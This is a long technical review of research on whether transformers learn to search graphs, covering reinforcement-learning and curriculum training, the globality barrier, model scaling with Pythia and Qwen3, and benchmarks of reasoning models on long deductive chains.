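*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* studies a network searching for a goal in a hidden tree, where every vertex that isn't a leaf has *k* children. The network receives only the current vertex and whether it is an inner vertex, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can move up to the parent or down to a numbered child, and repeating an action at the same vertex ends the attempt. It learns without examples of correct searches, through reinforcement learning, which strengthens the actions that precede a reward. The only reward comes at the goal.

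One attention head learns to avoid children that the network has already tried. The other learns to go up from a wrong leaf and down from an inner vertex. Both can learn this from trees of depth 1, because the network has to try the leaves one after another. But the only inner vertex in such a tree is the root, which has no parent, so the network can't learn from these trees to go back up from an inner vertex whose children have all failed.

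This gap explains why success falls steeply on deeper trees. The network gets stuck in the first subtree that doesn't contain the goal, so it succeeds only if it picks the right child at every level except the last. With *k* children per vertex and depth *l*, that happens about once in *k*^(*l*−1) attempts, or once in 100 for ten children and depth 3. At depth 2, a wrong choice at the root forces the network to leave a vertex whose children it has all tried. Training on depth-2 trees strengthens the penalty on tried children until going up scores higher than trying any of them again. The same comparison works at every level of a deeper tree.

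The guarantee for deeper trees requires more training at depth 2. The paper's bound on training time grows in proportion to *k*^*L*, the largest possible number of leaves at the maximum depth *L*, because a longer search has more chances to go wrong. In experiments with three children per vertex, the network trained for 1,000 updates at depth 1 and 49,600 at depth 2. Tests on random trees up to depth 4 broadly agreed with the theory. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also reports signs of generalization to deeper trees in transformers trained from scratch to imitate search strategies on unknown trees.

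### When narrow data is enough

Random numbering alone doesn't make a narrow training set sufficient. Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star graphs also had a single shape and random vertex numbers, but predicting the later tokens in the answer gave the network no practice at the lookups needed for the first move. A written depth-first search, however long, repeats three kinds of decision: enter an unvisited child, skip a visited one, or go back. A small training set can contain them all. Trees of depth 1 leave one out, so networks trained on them fail.

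The proofs also give the networks help that Saparov and colleagues' depth-first networks did not have:

| Study | What training adjusts | Starting weights | Backtracking in one pass | Training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Sojoudi | Second-layer attention only | Small, chosen values | One step | One shape, one size |
| *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* | A simplified two-head network, then one part of it | Zero | One step | Trees of depth 1, then 2 |
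| Saparov and colleagues | The whole network | Random | The whole backtrack distance | Many shapes and sizes |

In Ma and Sojoudi's proof, the fixed first layer links each vertex to the one before it, and the second layer already has the right rules for adding and subtracting points, so the model only has to learn which tokens each head should attend to. Even then, if all the weights begin equal, the backtracking head may never become active, depending on how the calculation treats a score of exactly zero. The proof for hidden trees assumes that the goal is equally likely to be in any branch and that the representations of different vertices don't overlap. It also freezes most of the network before training at depth 2.

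These results are consistent with the difficulty that Saparov and colleagues found. Ma and Sojoudi's bound guarantees eventual success at each graph size, but it contains a constant that depends on the number of vertices in an unspecified way, so it can't be used to work out how much longer a larger graph takes. The most direct way to connect the two findings would be to add the return moves to Saparov and colleagues' training data and train the whole network from random weights. If larger graphs then became much easier, the long jumps back would be the main obstacle. If not, the difficulty would more likely be in learning to look up edges and check the record, which Ma and Sojoudi's network can partly do before training begins.

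## Curricula that lengthen the lookahead in stages

A transformer that doesn't write out its search steps must do the whole search in one forward pass, and networks trained this way only on long problems often learn nothing. A curriculum that starts with easy problems and adds harder ones in stages can overcome this. Huang and colleagues used one to teach a small pretrained language model to pick the right next step in proofs with lookaheads up to 256. It is still unclear what procedure the model learned, and the order of the problems seems to matter much less when models write out their reasoning.

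### What each extra step costs

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much data longer chains need. They trained the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on facts about invented people and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", which takes two hops, one per relation. The facts are not in the input, so the network has to memorize them during training and combine them in a single forward pass.

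In the larger of two datasets, each question starts from one of 100 people, and each hop can use any of 20 relations. The table shows the smallest training set, among the sizes tried, that gave at least 80% accuracy on new questions.

| Hops | Possible questions | Questions needed without easier ones | Questions needed with a curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | – |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000, plus 32,000 easier ones |
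| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 100,000, plus 132,000 easier ones |

Each extra hop required ten times as many questions. The transition was also abrupt, since a million four-hop questions gave an accuracy of only 6.3%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible combinations of relations. When they fixed the first two relations, 20,000 four-hop questions were enough. But that change also lets the network memorize where the first two hops lead from each person, so it has fewer lookups to chain. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of fewer combinations from the effect of fewer lookups.

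The curriculum began with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop questions, with the same total number of training steps. It cut the number of four-hop questions needed by a factor of 20, or closer to a factor of nine if the easier questions are counted too. The amount of training data needed still rose from three hops to four.

Mixing the same questions together from the start hardly helped on this dataset. Accuracy was only 7.2% even with a million four-hop questions. On the smaller dataset, which has ten relations, mixing halved the number of four-hop questions needed, and the curriculum halved it again.

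The trained networks looked up one person after another in successive layers. Yao and colleagues used activation patching to track when these lookups appeared during training. In ordinary training, the lookups for the first three hops all appeared around step 17,000. With the curriculum, the first lookup appeared in the first stage, and later stages added the others. The curriculum therefore let the network learn one lookup at a time, much as mixed arm lengths did on path-star graphs.

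### The globality barrier

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why direct training fails. Its main example is the cycle task. The input lists the edges of either one cycle of 2*n* vertices or two separate cycles of *n* vertices, and the network has to decide whether a path joins two given vertices. If the two vertices are in the same cycle, they are *n* steps apart.

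Suppose *n* is 4. Every vertex has one edge in and one edge out in both kinds of graph, so counting edges can't distinguish them. Looking at any three edges doesn't help either, because every pattern of three edges is equally common in both. Any evidence of which kind a graph is requires looking at four or more edges.

The *globality* of a task is the smallest number of input tokens that one must examine together to get useful information about the answer, beyond what the overall token counts give. The cycle task has a globality of at least *n*. High globality makes a task hard to learn because training improves a network in small steps. A pattern that predicts the answer slightly better than chance lowers the loss a little, and training can build on it. If no pattern involving only a few tokens helps predict the answer, training has nothing to start from.

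Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to beat chance only if globality stays constant as the problems grow. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that training fails on a variant of the cycle task with one cycle or three. This barrier to learning can apply even when weights that solve the task exist. In their experiments, a network with 10 million parameters learned the cycle task up to *n* = 6 but failed at 7, despite training on about 51 million fresh examples.

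According to the theory, removing shortcuts can leave a network with nothing easy to learn. On random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges, the same kind of network soon reached about 80% accuracy. It mostly answered "not connected" when no edge left the start or none entered the goal, a rule that is right about 82% of the time. The cycle task removes this cue, and at larger sizes it has no other easy one.

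Including easier problems can help a network learn harder ones. When Abbe and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of sizes from 2 to 7, the network began to learn size 7 within 30,000 iterations. Without the mixture, it had not begun to after 100,000. A curriculum that added the next size whenever accuracy reached 95% achieved high accuracy slightly faster. Most of the benefit here, unlike in Yao and colleagues' larger dataset, came from including easy problems rather than from adding sizes in stages.

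Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, prove a similar result for chains of rearrangements. Each problem lists *k* ways of rearranging a set of items. The network has to alternate these with *k* hidden rearrangements, which stay the same in every problem, and report where one item ends up. If all the problems have length *k*, a learner that relies on averages over the data, a standard stand-in for training by gradient descent, needs either data or computation that grows exponentially with *k*.

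Adding problems of lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on reduces the growth to a polynomial in *k*. The network learns the hidden rearrangements from the shortest problems, and learns from longer ones how to join two results of half the length. Wang and colleagues prove that this works whether the lengths are presented in stages or mixed together. Their theory explains why easy problems help, but not why presenting them first made such a difference in the multi-hop experiment.

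### The lookahead and label curriculum

Huang and colleagues wrote their path-finding problems as short proofs with invented attributes. In one of the smallest, Krystal is "ugphi" and the task is to prove that Krystal is "asico". Two rules lead there through "nwazao", while two others lead from "ugphi" through "itaema" to "isum". The model has to answer "nwazao" in a single pass, before writing any other steps. (An invented word can take several tokens, but none of them is a written reasoning step.)

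In stage *k* of the curriculum, the generator draws each problem's lookahead uniformly from 1 to *ks*, where *s* is the step size. With a step size of 8, the limit rises from 8 to 16 to 24. The model moves to the next stage once it has trained for at least 200 steps and answered 98% of the last 800 training examples correctly. Keeping the easier problems in each stage helps prevent the model from forgetting how to solve them.

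The pool of invented labels also grows. A problem at a stage's maximum lookahead *L* has a correct chain and a wrong chain, each with *L* edges, that share only their starting attribute. It therefore needs 2*L* + 1 labels, and the pool contains 2*L* + 2. At a lookahead of 256, the model has to choose between two chains whose 512 rules in total appear in random order.

With a budget of 100,000 petaFLOPs (a petaFLOP is 10^15 arithmetic operations), Qwen3-0.6B reached a lookahead of 128 when the pool grew during training, compared with 96 when the pool had its final size from the start. Huang and colleagues suggest that a small pool discourages memorization because the model sees each label in more varied contexts.

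Pools of 3*L* + 2 and 4*L* + 2 labels slowed progress, and those runs reached lookaheads of 72 and 64. These pools also gave the deepest problems three and four branches instead of two. The largest problems mastered in the runs with two, three and four branches contained 257, 217 and 257 attributes, so the total size of a problem may limit progress as much as its lookahead does.

### With and without the curriculum

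The main comparison used a step size of 8. The baseline was the same model trained on the full range of lookaheads from the start, so it saw easy problems too. This table shows how much computation, in thousands of petaFLOPs, each training method needed to reach 98% accuracy on held-out problems.

| Maximum lookahead | With curriculum | Without curriculum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 66.5 | 82.8 | 1.25 |
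| 104 | 66.5 | 106 | 1.59 |
| 112 | 74.3 | 140 | 1.89 |
| 120 | 74.3 | 106 | 1.42 |
| 128 | 81.8 | 186 | 2.27 |
| 256 | 259 | never reached 98% | – |

Up to 128, the curriculum saved computation but did not affect whether the model succeeded. At 256, the baseline trained without the curriculum levelled off at about 45%. On a two-chain problem, a model that finds both rules leading from the start and picks one at random is right half the time, so the baseline may have learned only to look up a single rule.

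The curriculum model's 98% score at 256 slightly overstates the lookahead it can handle. Lookaheads from 247 to 256 make up only 4% of the test problems, so a model that guessed on those and solved the rest would still score 98%. Even then, it would handle lookaheads up to about 246, which hardly changes the result.

Progress also depended on how much the lookahead increased at each stage. With increments of 64 the model stalled at a lookahead of 128, and with increments of 32 it stalled at 192. With increments of 8 or 16 it reached 256 within 300,000 petaFLOPs. Smaller increments didn't cause stalls, but progress was slower. On the same budget, the model reached 212 with increments of 4 and only 145 with increments of 1. Part of the delay may come from the minimum stage length, since increments of 1 require 256 stages of at least 200 training steps each, or at least 51,200 steps in total.

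Huang and colleagues point out that larger steps make the curriculum more like ordinary training, which is a single step to the final lookahead. Even so, the steps had to be surprisingly small. In Wang and colleagues' proof, each stage can double the length of the chain, whereas this model could not get from 128 to 192 in one step.

### Transfer to other reasoning tasks

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the skill carried over to 14 reasoning benchmarks. They trained a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, up to a lookahead of 48. Ordinary instruction-following examples made up 6% of the data. For comparison, they trained one copy on the same data mixture without the curriculum and another only on instruction examples, both with the same amount of computation. The table gives accuracy on eight of the benchmarks and the unweighted average over all 14.

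| Benchmark | Curriculum | No curriculum | Instructions only | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (proofs from rules; true, false or unknown) | 54.9 | 40.6 | 47.8 | 40.3 |
| ProofWriter (true or false) | 67.9 | 55.2 | 58.0 | 52.7 |
| PrOntoQA (chains of up to 64 rules) | 57.1 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| ZebraLogic (constraint puzzles) | 53.5 | 48.3 | 53.2 | 25.5 |
| JustLogic (deduction without world knowledge) | 53.5 | 46.1 | 55.7 | 60.9 |
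| RuleTaker (deduction from rules) | 60.0 | 58.8 | 70.4 | 67.8 |
| ProverQA (logic with irrelevant facts) | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| NLGraph (graph problems in words) | 43.7 | 46.2 | 39.5 | 35.8 |
| Average of all 14 | 53.0 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 47.7 |

The curriculum model beat the copy trained without a curriculum on 11 benchmarks, eight of them by a statistically significant margin, and lost on three, none significantly. The instruction-only copy came closer, averaging only 1.2 points below the curriculum model and beating it on six benchmarks. The original model beat the curriculum model on four. On ZebraLogic, nearly all of the curriculum model's improvement over the original seems to come from the instruction data.

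Every score comes from a single training run. The significance tests account for the choice of test questions but not for chance differences between runs, which could be large. On the first version of ProofWriter, the model scored 41.1% when the curriculum had reached a lookahead of 8, 33.6% at 16, 39.3% at 32 and 54.9% at 48. Because the gain appears only at the last checkpoint, it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

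PrOntoQA is the most informative benchmark here because it resembles the training problems. Huang and colleagues extended it to eight chain lengths from 1 to 64 steps, all but the longest within the distance the model had mastered. The model scored 57.1%, where guessing gives 50%. The unfamiliar format may explain the low score, since the questions ask whether a statement is true instead of asking for the next step, but a model whose search worked equally well in both formats should have scored far higher.

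The benchmarks also allowed almost no written reasoning. Huang and colleagues hope that longer lookahead will shorten chains of thought by reducing wrong turns, but they leave testing this to future work.

### Why ordering may not help written reasoning

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no reliable benefit from ordering training problems by difficulty. They fine-tuned models, including Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, to write out solutions to arithmetic word problems and to puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Some models learned from worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers. They tested the models on harder problems than those used in training.

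They compared random order with four schedules, two that moved towards harder problems and two towards easier ones. One added a harder level in each phase and kept the earlier levels, which is close to Huang and colleagues' rule. None of the schedules was consistently better than random order. For example, Qwen3-0.6B solved 20% of arithmetic problems with at least 11 steps before training. After reinforcement learning on problems of one to five steps, it solved 28% when the order was random and 30% when difficulty increased.

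This doesn't contradict the results for implicit reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B could already solve 66% of the five-step problems before training, so it could learn from even the hardest training problems. Writing out the steps also breaks a long problem into short ones. A curriculum helps less under these conditions than when a model can only guess at the long problems.

The studies also measured different things. Up to a lookahead of 128, Huang and colleagues' curriculum saved computation without changing the accuracy the model could eventually reach. Mordig and colleagues fixed the number of training steps and did not study how quickly models learned. Their phases lasted a set time, whereas Huang and colleagues' model moved on only after reaching 98%. Mordig and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the schedule to a model's performance might work better.

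### What the model may have learned

Problems at the maximum lookahead in Huang and colleagues' curriculum offer few obvious shortcuts. Both chains have the same length, and the first attribute on each appears in the same number of rules. The presence of a label is also almost uninformative, because each of these problems uses all but one of the labels in the pool.

However, these problems are path-star graphs with two arms, so a model can work back from the goal without meeting a fork. A model that relied on this could fail when two rules led to the same attribute, as may have happened to Saparov and colleagues' star-trained network on naive graphs. A simple test would be to add a few rules that create such forks to the two-chain problems, without changing the lookahead.

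Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, which limits the procedures it could be using. It can't reach 256 by following one rule per layer, even working from both ends at once. Repeated doubling would fit, since Wang and colleagues' construction for chains of shuffles needs only nine layers at this length.

Joining shorter pieces, as Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-trained network does, might also be enough. If each piece grew by one edge per layer and the chain from the goal added one piece per layer, the chain would cover 1 + 2 + 3 + … steps and pass 256 at the 23rd layer. That would just fit into the model's 28 layers, but the model also needs some of them to read the sentences and recognize labels that span several tokens.

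The stalled runs fit poorly with the simplest version of doubling. A model that had learned to look 128 steps ahead by doubling would need only one more round to reach 256, yet the run that lengthened the lookahead by 64 at each stage could not even reach 192. Its merges may have joined smaller sets than they could have, as in Saparov and colleagues' networks, or the extra labels may have held it back. Qwen3's causal mask also makes doubling over a shuffled list harder.

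Huang and colleagues did not inspect the trained model. Saparov and colleagues' method would take a lot of compute here, because 512 rules take up thousands of tokens. Alongside activation patching, Yao and colleagues used a technique that needs less compute: they trained a simple classifier to predict the intermediate people from each layer's output. A similar classifier could be trained on the two-chain problems to predict which attribute lies a given number of steps ahead. If the model doubles its reach, the greatest distance at which the classifier succeeds should roughly double from one layer to the next, but it should grow much more slowly if the model builds pieces that grow by one edge per layer.

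## Whether larger models solve larger search problems

In 2025, Saparov and colleagues concluded that making a transformer larger doesn't help it learn to search larger graphs. In 2026, Huang and colleagues found that larger models got much further through their curriculum than smaller ones. These results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the benefit of size in the curriculum runs appeared on longer problems than the small networks in the 2025 study faced. Pretraining, which those networks lacked, also made a very large difference.

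### Small networks on growing graphs

Saparov and colleagues first kept the network size fixed and enlarged the graphs. They trained eight-layer networks with a hidden dimension of 16 on balanced graphs, using 14 random seeds for each maximum number of vertices. A run counted as successful if it reached 99.5% accuracy on the training problems within 236 million examples. As the graphs grew, the share of successful runs fell towards zero, and even the best successful run's loss on naive graphs rose at an increasing rate.

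This shows that success became rare within a fixed training budget, not that it became impossible. If each run had a 19% chance of success, all 14 would fail about one time in twenty. More training may also help. The six-layer network that solved balanced graphs of up to 41 vertices was trained on 883 million examples, in batches four times as large.

The researchers then fixed the graphs at 31 vertices and varied the network's size by widening it, with four seeds per size. The loss first fell to about 1, which means giving the right vertex a probability of about 37%, and fell again only when a network learned the task. Larger networks reached a loss of about 1 sooner. But the number of examples needed for the second drop was not clearly related to size, and each example takes more computation in a larger network.

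All these networks were small. The six-layer network had a total width of about 190, including separate dimensions for tokens and positions, so it had a little over a million weights. Its design was also unusual, so Saparov and colleagues repeated both experiments with decoders closer to current language models, with a causal mask, learned token embeddings, and rotary position embeddings, which mark position by rotating the numbers that attention compares. With two seeds per setting, the decoders had the same trouble with larger graphs, and making them bigger again brought no clear benefit. Writing out the search didn't change this either. The researchers left open the possibility that much larger models, or a curriculum, might succeed.

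### The curriculum at four sizes

Huang and colleagues tested both possibilities at once with Pythia, a family of language models pretrained on the same amount of the same data. They raised the maximum lookahead by one at each stage and tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each model. A model's achieved lookahead is the maximum lookahead of the last stage it completed.

The table also includes Qwen3-0.6B and two models that started from random weights. M and B in the names stand for millions and billions of parameters. The fitted ceiling is an estimate of the longest lookahead a model would ever reach with this training.

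| Model | Starting weights | Achieved lookahead | Computation (million petaFLOPs) | Fitted ceiling | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Pretrained | 9 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Pythia-410M | Pretrained | 46 | 2.0 | 51 | 49–57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Pretrained | 75 | 5.0 | 82 | 78–83 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Pretrained | 133 | 2.6 | 235 | 175–315 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Random | 35 | 6.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Pretrained | 244 | 1.5 | 324 | 304–404 |
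| Qwen3-0.6B | Random | 61 | 4.8 | 120 | – |

Differences in training length don't explain the order of the Pythia models. After a million petaFLOPs each, the four models had reached lookaheads of 9, 44, 58 and 94, from smallest to largest. Larger models started more slowly, though. After 100,000 petaFLOPs, Pythia-2.8B had reached 31, slightly behind Pythia-1.4B at 34.

Pythia-160M stalled at a lookahead of 9 despite training on about a trillion tokens. Huang and colleagues suggest that it lacks the capacity to go further, but the number of parameters can't be the whole reason, because the six-layer network that Saparov and colleagues trained was more than a hundred times smaller and handled lookaheads of up to 20. Its input was easier, with three tokens per edge and no causal mask, whereas Pythia-160M had to find the same connections in sentences full of invented words.

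### A ceiling or a slow climb?

Every model needed more and more computation for each additional step of lookahead, partly because the problems get longer. A problem with lookahead *L* has up to 2*L* rules, so doubling *L* roughly doubles the computation per training step. If each stage took the same number of training steps, total computation would grow with the square of *L*, so *L* would grow with the square root of computation. In practice, *L* grew more slowly than that.

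Huang and colleagues fitted two curves to each run. With *C* as the computation used so far, the power law is

*L* = *aC*^*p* + *L*₀

and the saturating exponential is

*L* = *L*max · (1 − exp(−(*C*/*C*₀)^*k*))

The fits set *L*₀ to zero, so under the power law every tenfold increase in computation multiplies the lookahead by the same factor, without limit. Under the saturating exponential, the lookahead levels off towards a ceiling, *L*max, and reaches 63% of it when *C* equals *C*₀.

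For Pythia-1.4B, the power law's exponent *p* is 0.228, so ten times the computation multiplies the lookahead by about 1.7. The saturating exponential has a ceiling of 82 and a *C*₀ of 500,000 petaFLOPs. The model had reached a lookahead of 75 at 5 million petaFLOPs, where the power law gives about 82 and the saturating exponential about 74. At 50 million petaFLOPs, the power law would give about 140 and the saturating exponential about 82.

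The saturating exponential has an advantage when judged on the data used to fit it, because with a very high ceiling it can imitate a power law. A fairer test is to fit both curves to the first 70% of the stages and predict the rest. These are the typical errors (root mean square), in steps of lookahead:

| Model | Power law | Saturating exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16.1 | 0.7 |
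| Pythia-2.8B | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.9 | 17.1 |

The errors within a run are related, since a curve that is too high at one stage will usually be too high at the next. For their significance test, Huang and colleagues therefore predicted how many training steps each stage took, which also removes the effect of longer problems. The saturating exponential did significantly better for every model except Pythia-2.8B. For Pythia-1.4B, the difference was significant only when they fitted the curves to the first 70% of stages, and not at the other splits they tried.

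Estimating the two lower ceilings required little extrapolation, because Pythia-410M had reached about 90% of its fitted ceiling and Pythia-1.4B had reached 91%. The last five stages that Pythia-1.4B completed took 42% of its computation, so it had clearly almost stopped progressing.

The ceiling of 235 for Pythia-2.8B is much less certain. The model had reached only 57% of it, and when Huang and colleagues fitted the curves to training steps, they could not identify a ceiling and both curves made the same predictions. Qwen3-0.6B had reached three quarters of its ceiling when trained from pretrained weights, but only half when trained from random weights.

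The intervals in the first table don't cover all of this uncertainty. They come from resampling the stages of a single run, so they leave out differences between random seeds, which were large in Saparov and colleagues' experiments. Resampling longer blocks of stages also raised the upper limits for Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-0.6B substantially.

A model's ceiling also depends on its training schedule. Qwen3-0.6B needed 1.5 million petaFLOPs to reach a lookahead of 244 when each stage added one step, but it reached 256 within 300,000 petaFLOPs when each stage added eight. Because the schedule makes that much difference, 324 should not be read as a fixed property of the network. The evidence that size helps is stronger than the evidence for any particular ceiling, because Pythia-2.8B had already gone more than 50 steps past 82, the ceiling fitted to Pythia-1.4B.

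### Comparing the same problem size

Saparov and colleagues asked how much training a network needs for graphs of a fixed size, whereas the achieved lookahead measures how far a model gets. Huang and colleagues also recorded when each model completed each stage, which allows a closer comparison. The table gives the computation needed, in thousands of petaFLOPs.

| Lookahead | Attributes in the largest problems | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
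|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 33 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 15.2 |
| 24 | 49 | 34 | 28 | 34 |
| 32 | 65 | 134 | 74 | 102 |
| 48 | 97 | – | 385 | 212 |
| 64 | 129 | – | 1,650 | 347 |

Problems with a lookahead of 16 have up to 33 attributes, close to the 31 vertices in Saparov and colleagues' test. At that lookahead, the largest model, Pythia-2.8B, needed twice as much computation as each of the other two. It needed 0.9 billion training tokens, the same as Pythia-1.4B, while Pythia-410M needed 3.1 billion. Pythia-2.8B needed the least computation of the three only once the lookahead reached somewhere between 32 and 48.

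If Huang and colleagues had stopped at 33 attributes and compared only these three models, they might also have concluded that a larger model doesn't need less compute to learn to search. Pythia-160M is an exception, because it needed 253,000 petaFLOPs to reach a lookahead of 8, more than 300 times as much as Pythia-410M.

### Curriculum, pretraining and size

Larger models may benefit from their size only because of the curriculum. Nobody has tested this, because Huang and colleagues trained only Qwen3-0.6B without a curriculum. That model still reached a lookahead of 128, so staged training isn't necessary to solve graphs with lookaheads well beyond those the small networks handled. Training all four Pythia models on the full range of lookaheads from the start would show whether the larger ones still do better.

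Pythia-1.4B and Qwen3-0.6B both reached larger lookaheads when they started from pretrained weights instead of random ones. With 1.5 million petaFLOPs, Pythia's lookahead was 63 with pretraining and 23 without, and Qwen3's was 244 with pretraining and 35 without. The pretrained models matched the lookaheads of the randomly initialized ones with about 53 times less computation for Pythia and 117 times less for Qwen3.

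Huang and colleagues also started the curriculum from versions of Pythia-1.4B saved partway through pretraining. The versions trained on about 2 billion and 21 billion tokens both reached a lookahead of 27 within 500,000 petaFLOPs, and the one trained on 210 billion reached 57. Much of the benefit therefore came from later pretraining, well after a model would have learned the simplest patterns in text.

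Pretraining could reconcile the two results if larger models gain more from it that they can later use for search. Saparov and colleagues' networks all started from random weights, so they would have missed that gain. But the only two models that Huang and colleagues trained from random weights belong to different families, and the smaller one got further. Training all four Pythia models on the curriculum from random weights would separate the effects of size and pretraining.

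The comparison between families also shows that parameter count is a poor guide. Qwen3-0.6B has less than half as many parameters as Pythia-1.4B but got more than three times as far. Heavier pretraining probably explains some of this, but Qwen3-0.6B was also ahead when both models were trained from random weights, reaching 61 against Pythia-1.4B's 35 with less computation. The architecture, tokenization, or training settings must matter too.

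Size can mean width or depth. Saparov and colleagues widened their networks, while larger Pythia models are often deeper as well, with 12, 24, 24 and 32 layers in the four models. Extra layers allow more rounds of path merging, though eight layers are plenty for a graph of 31 vertices, whose longest balanced lookahead is 15. Depth can't explain the whole benefit of size in the curriculum runs, because Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers but have fitted ceilings of 51 and 82.

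### When the shape of the graph decides

The graphs differed too. Balanced graphs contain vertices with several parents, while the longest curriculum problems are two separate chains. Adding a third or fourth chain slowed the curriculum for Qwen3-0.6B. Huang and colleagues didn't repeat that test on models of other sizes, so it's unclear whether larger models would do better with more branches.

Evidence from a different task suggests that the value of size can depend on a graph's shape. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov trained four-layer networks to answer whether a path joins two vertices of a single graph that the network learns during training. They varied the length of each token's representation from 32 to 1,024 numbers, with ten seeds per setting.

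On a two-dimensional grid of 100 vertices, larger networks did better on pairs of vertices left out of training, and accuracy approached 100%. Comparing coordinates is enough to tell whether one vertex can reach another on this grid. For example, (1, 2) can reach (3, 2) but not (3, 1), because edges only increase a coordinate. More width appears to help the network find suitable coordinates.

On a graph of 100 vertices split into ten separate chains, larger networks fitted the training pairs but had a higher loss on the test pairs, and their accuracy didn't improve. Enlarging the graph while keeping ten chains did raise test accuracy, from around 60% at 50 vertices to 80% at 100 and close to 100% at 200 or more.

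Larger graphs are easier here because they bring more training data. Ten chains of five vertices contain only 100 connected pairs, whereas ten chains of 20 contain 1,900. The test set doesn't grow with the graph, so it also removes a much larger share of the pairs from a small graph. Larger graphs were also easier on grids with up to five dimensions, where raising the number of vertices from 100 to 400 helped more than quadrupling the length of the token representations did.

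These networks never search a graph given in the input, so their results can't directly explain the curriculum runs. But they show that extra parameters help when a graph has a simple structure the network can represent, and don't make up for too few examples of a harder structure.

### Reasoning models on DeepRD

Commercial language models are far larger than these networks, and many write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Rameshkumar and colleagues tested several on the Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD), whose generator Huang and colleagues later adapted for their curriculum. It has 2,220 problems, with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches at the start. Each graph appears both as a list of edges, where the model must give the whole path, and as a proof in sentences, where it must give only the next step.

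On the hard portion of NLGraph, where the average lookahead is below 2, the ordinary language models DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 79% and 75%, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored 96% and 99%. On DeepRD's lists of edges, the reasoning models also stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than the ordinary models, but their accuracy dropped abruptly at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, and at smaller ones when there were more branches. In a small test at lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3, a stronger reasoning model, scored 10% with two branches and zero with more.

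The proofs were harder for the reasoning models, whose accuracy collapsed at lookaheads of roughly 16 to 32, then settled near random choice when there were two or four branches. After its curriculum, Qwen3-0.6B answered proofs with lookaheads of up to 256 in a single pass. The scores aren't directly comparable, because DeepRD's graphs are more varied than the two-chain problems used to test Qwen3-0.6B, but training on the right problems can matter more than size.

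R1's lead over V3 doesn't come from size either. R1 is V3 with further training in reasoning, so the two have the same number of parameters.

R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their output limits, and they tended to write less as the lookahead increased, so running out of room doesn't explain the collapse. Rameshkumar and colleagues examined R1's written reasoning to find the cause. In 20 cases where R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path, it missed a listed edge partway along a branch in 15 and an edge leaving the start in five. In 16 of 20 cases where it gave a wrong path, its reasoning included an edge that wasn't in the graph.

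Many of these failures come from misreading the list of edges rather than from failing to plan. Tests on single chains support this, because chains require no choice between branches and the models still failed on long ones, though they did better than on graphs with two branches. When Rameshkumar and colleagues listed the edges in path order, every model was nearly perfect.

### The newer models

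No one appears to have rerun DeepRD on models from 2026, but two benchmarks from October 2026 test similar abilities. Tran and Saparov (2026) built the problems in *GraphNIAH* from real citations between scientific papers. The input describes the papers and their references, and the model must decide whether a chain of citations, followed in either direction, connects two of the papers. An equally long wrong path leaves each end of the correct path, so working backwards from the goal doesn't avoid the search.

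One test covered eight models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Qwen3.5 families. When the path contained 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions, mostly because they answered "no". Asking for more reasoning effort didn't reliably help. The largest of the three Qwen3.5 models has 397 billion parameters, about eleven times as many as the smallest, with 35 billion, but its accuracy was still no better than chance at those path lengths. However, the test can't detect smaller differences between models when they are all guessing.

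Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, tested models on problems that require no search. The problems are small logic programs in which only one rule can prove each statement, so a model never has to choose between rules. The proofs are up to 22 steps deep, and the deepest problems have a median length of 62,000 tokens. Most of the eight models approached chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 67% at depth 20.

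Accuracy may overstate how well the models reasoned. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements, but its reasoning summary included the missing fact in only 34 of those cases.

To separate depth from length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four of the models questions of different depths about the same programs, which had a median length of about 2,600 tokens. Average accuracy on the simplest questions was 86%, compared with 99% when the programs were about 130 tokens long. On the longer programs, accuracy fell to 68% at depth 10. Long inputs and deep proofs therefore each cause errors, even when there are no wrong branches to explore.

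This suggests a way for larger models to solve larger problems without learning a better search procedure. Suppose a model writes out a path of 300 edges and finds each one correctly with probability 0.99. If it never corrects a mistake, it gets the whole path right about 5% of the time. With a probability of 0.999, it does so 74% of the time. Neither benchmark tested a model newer than GPT-5.6, and a newer one could do much better just by making fewer mistakes when it looks up edges.
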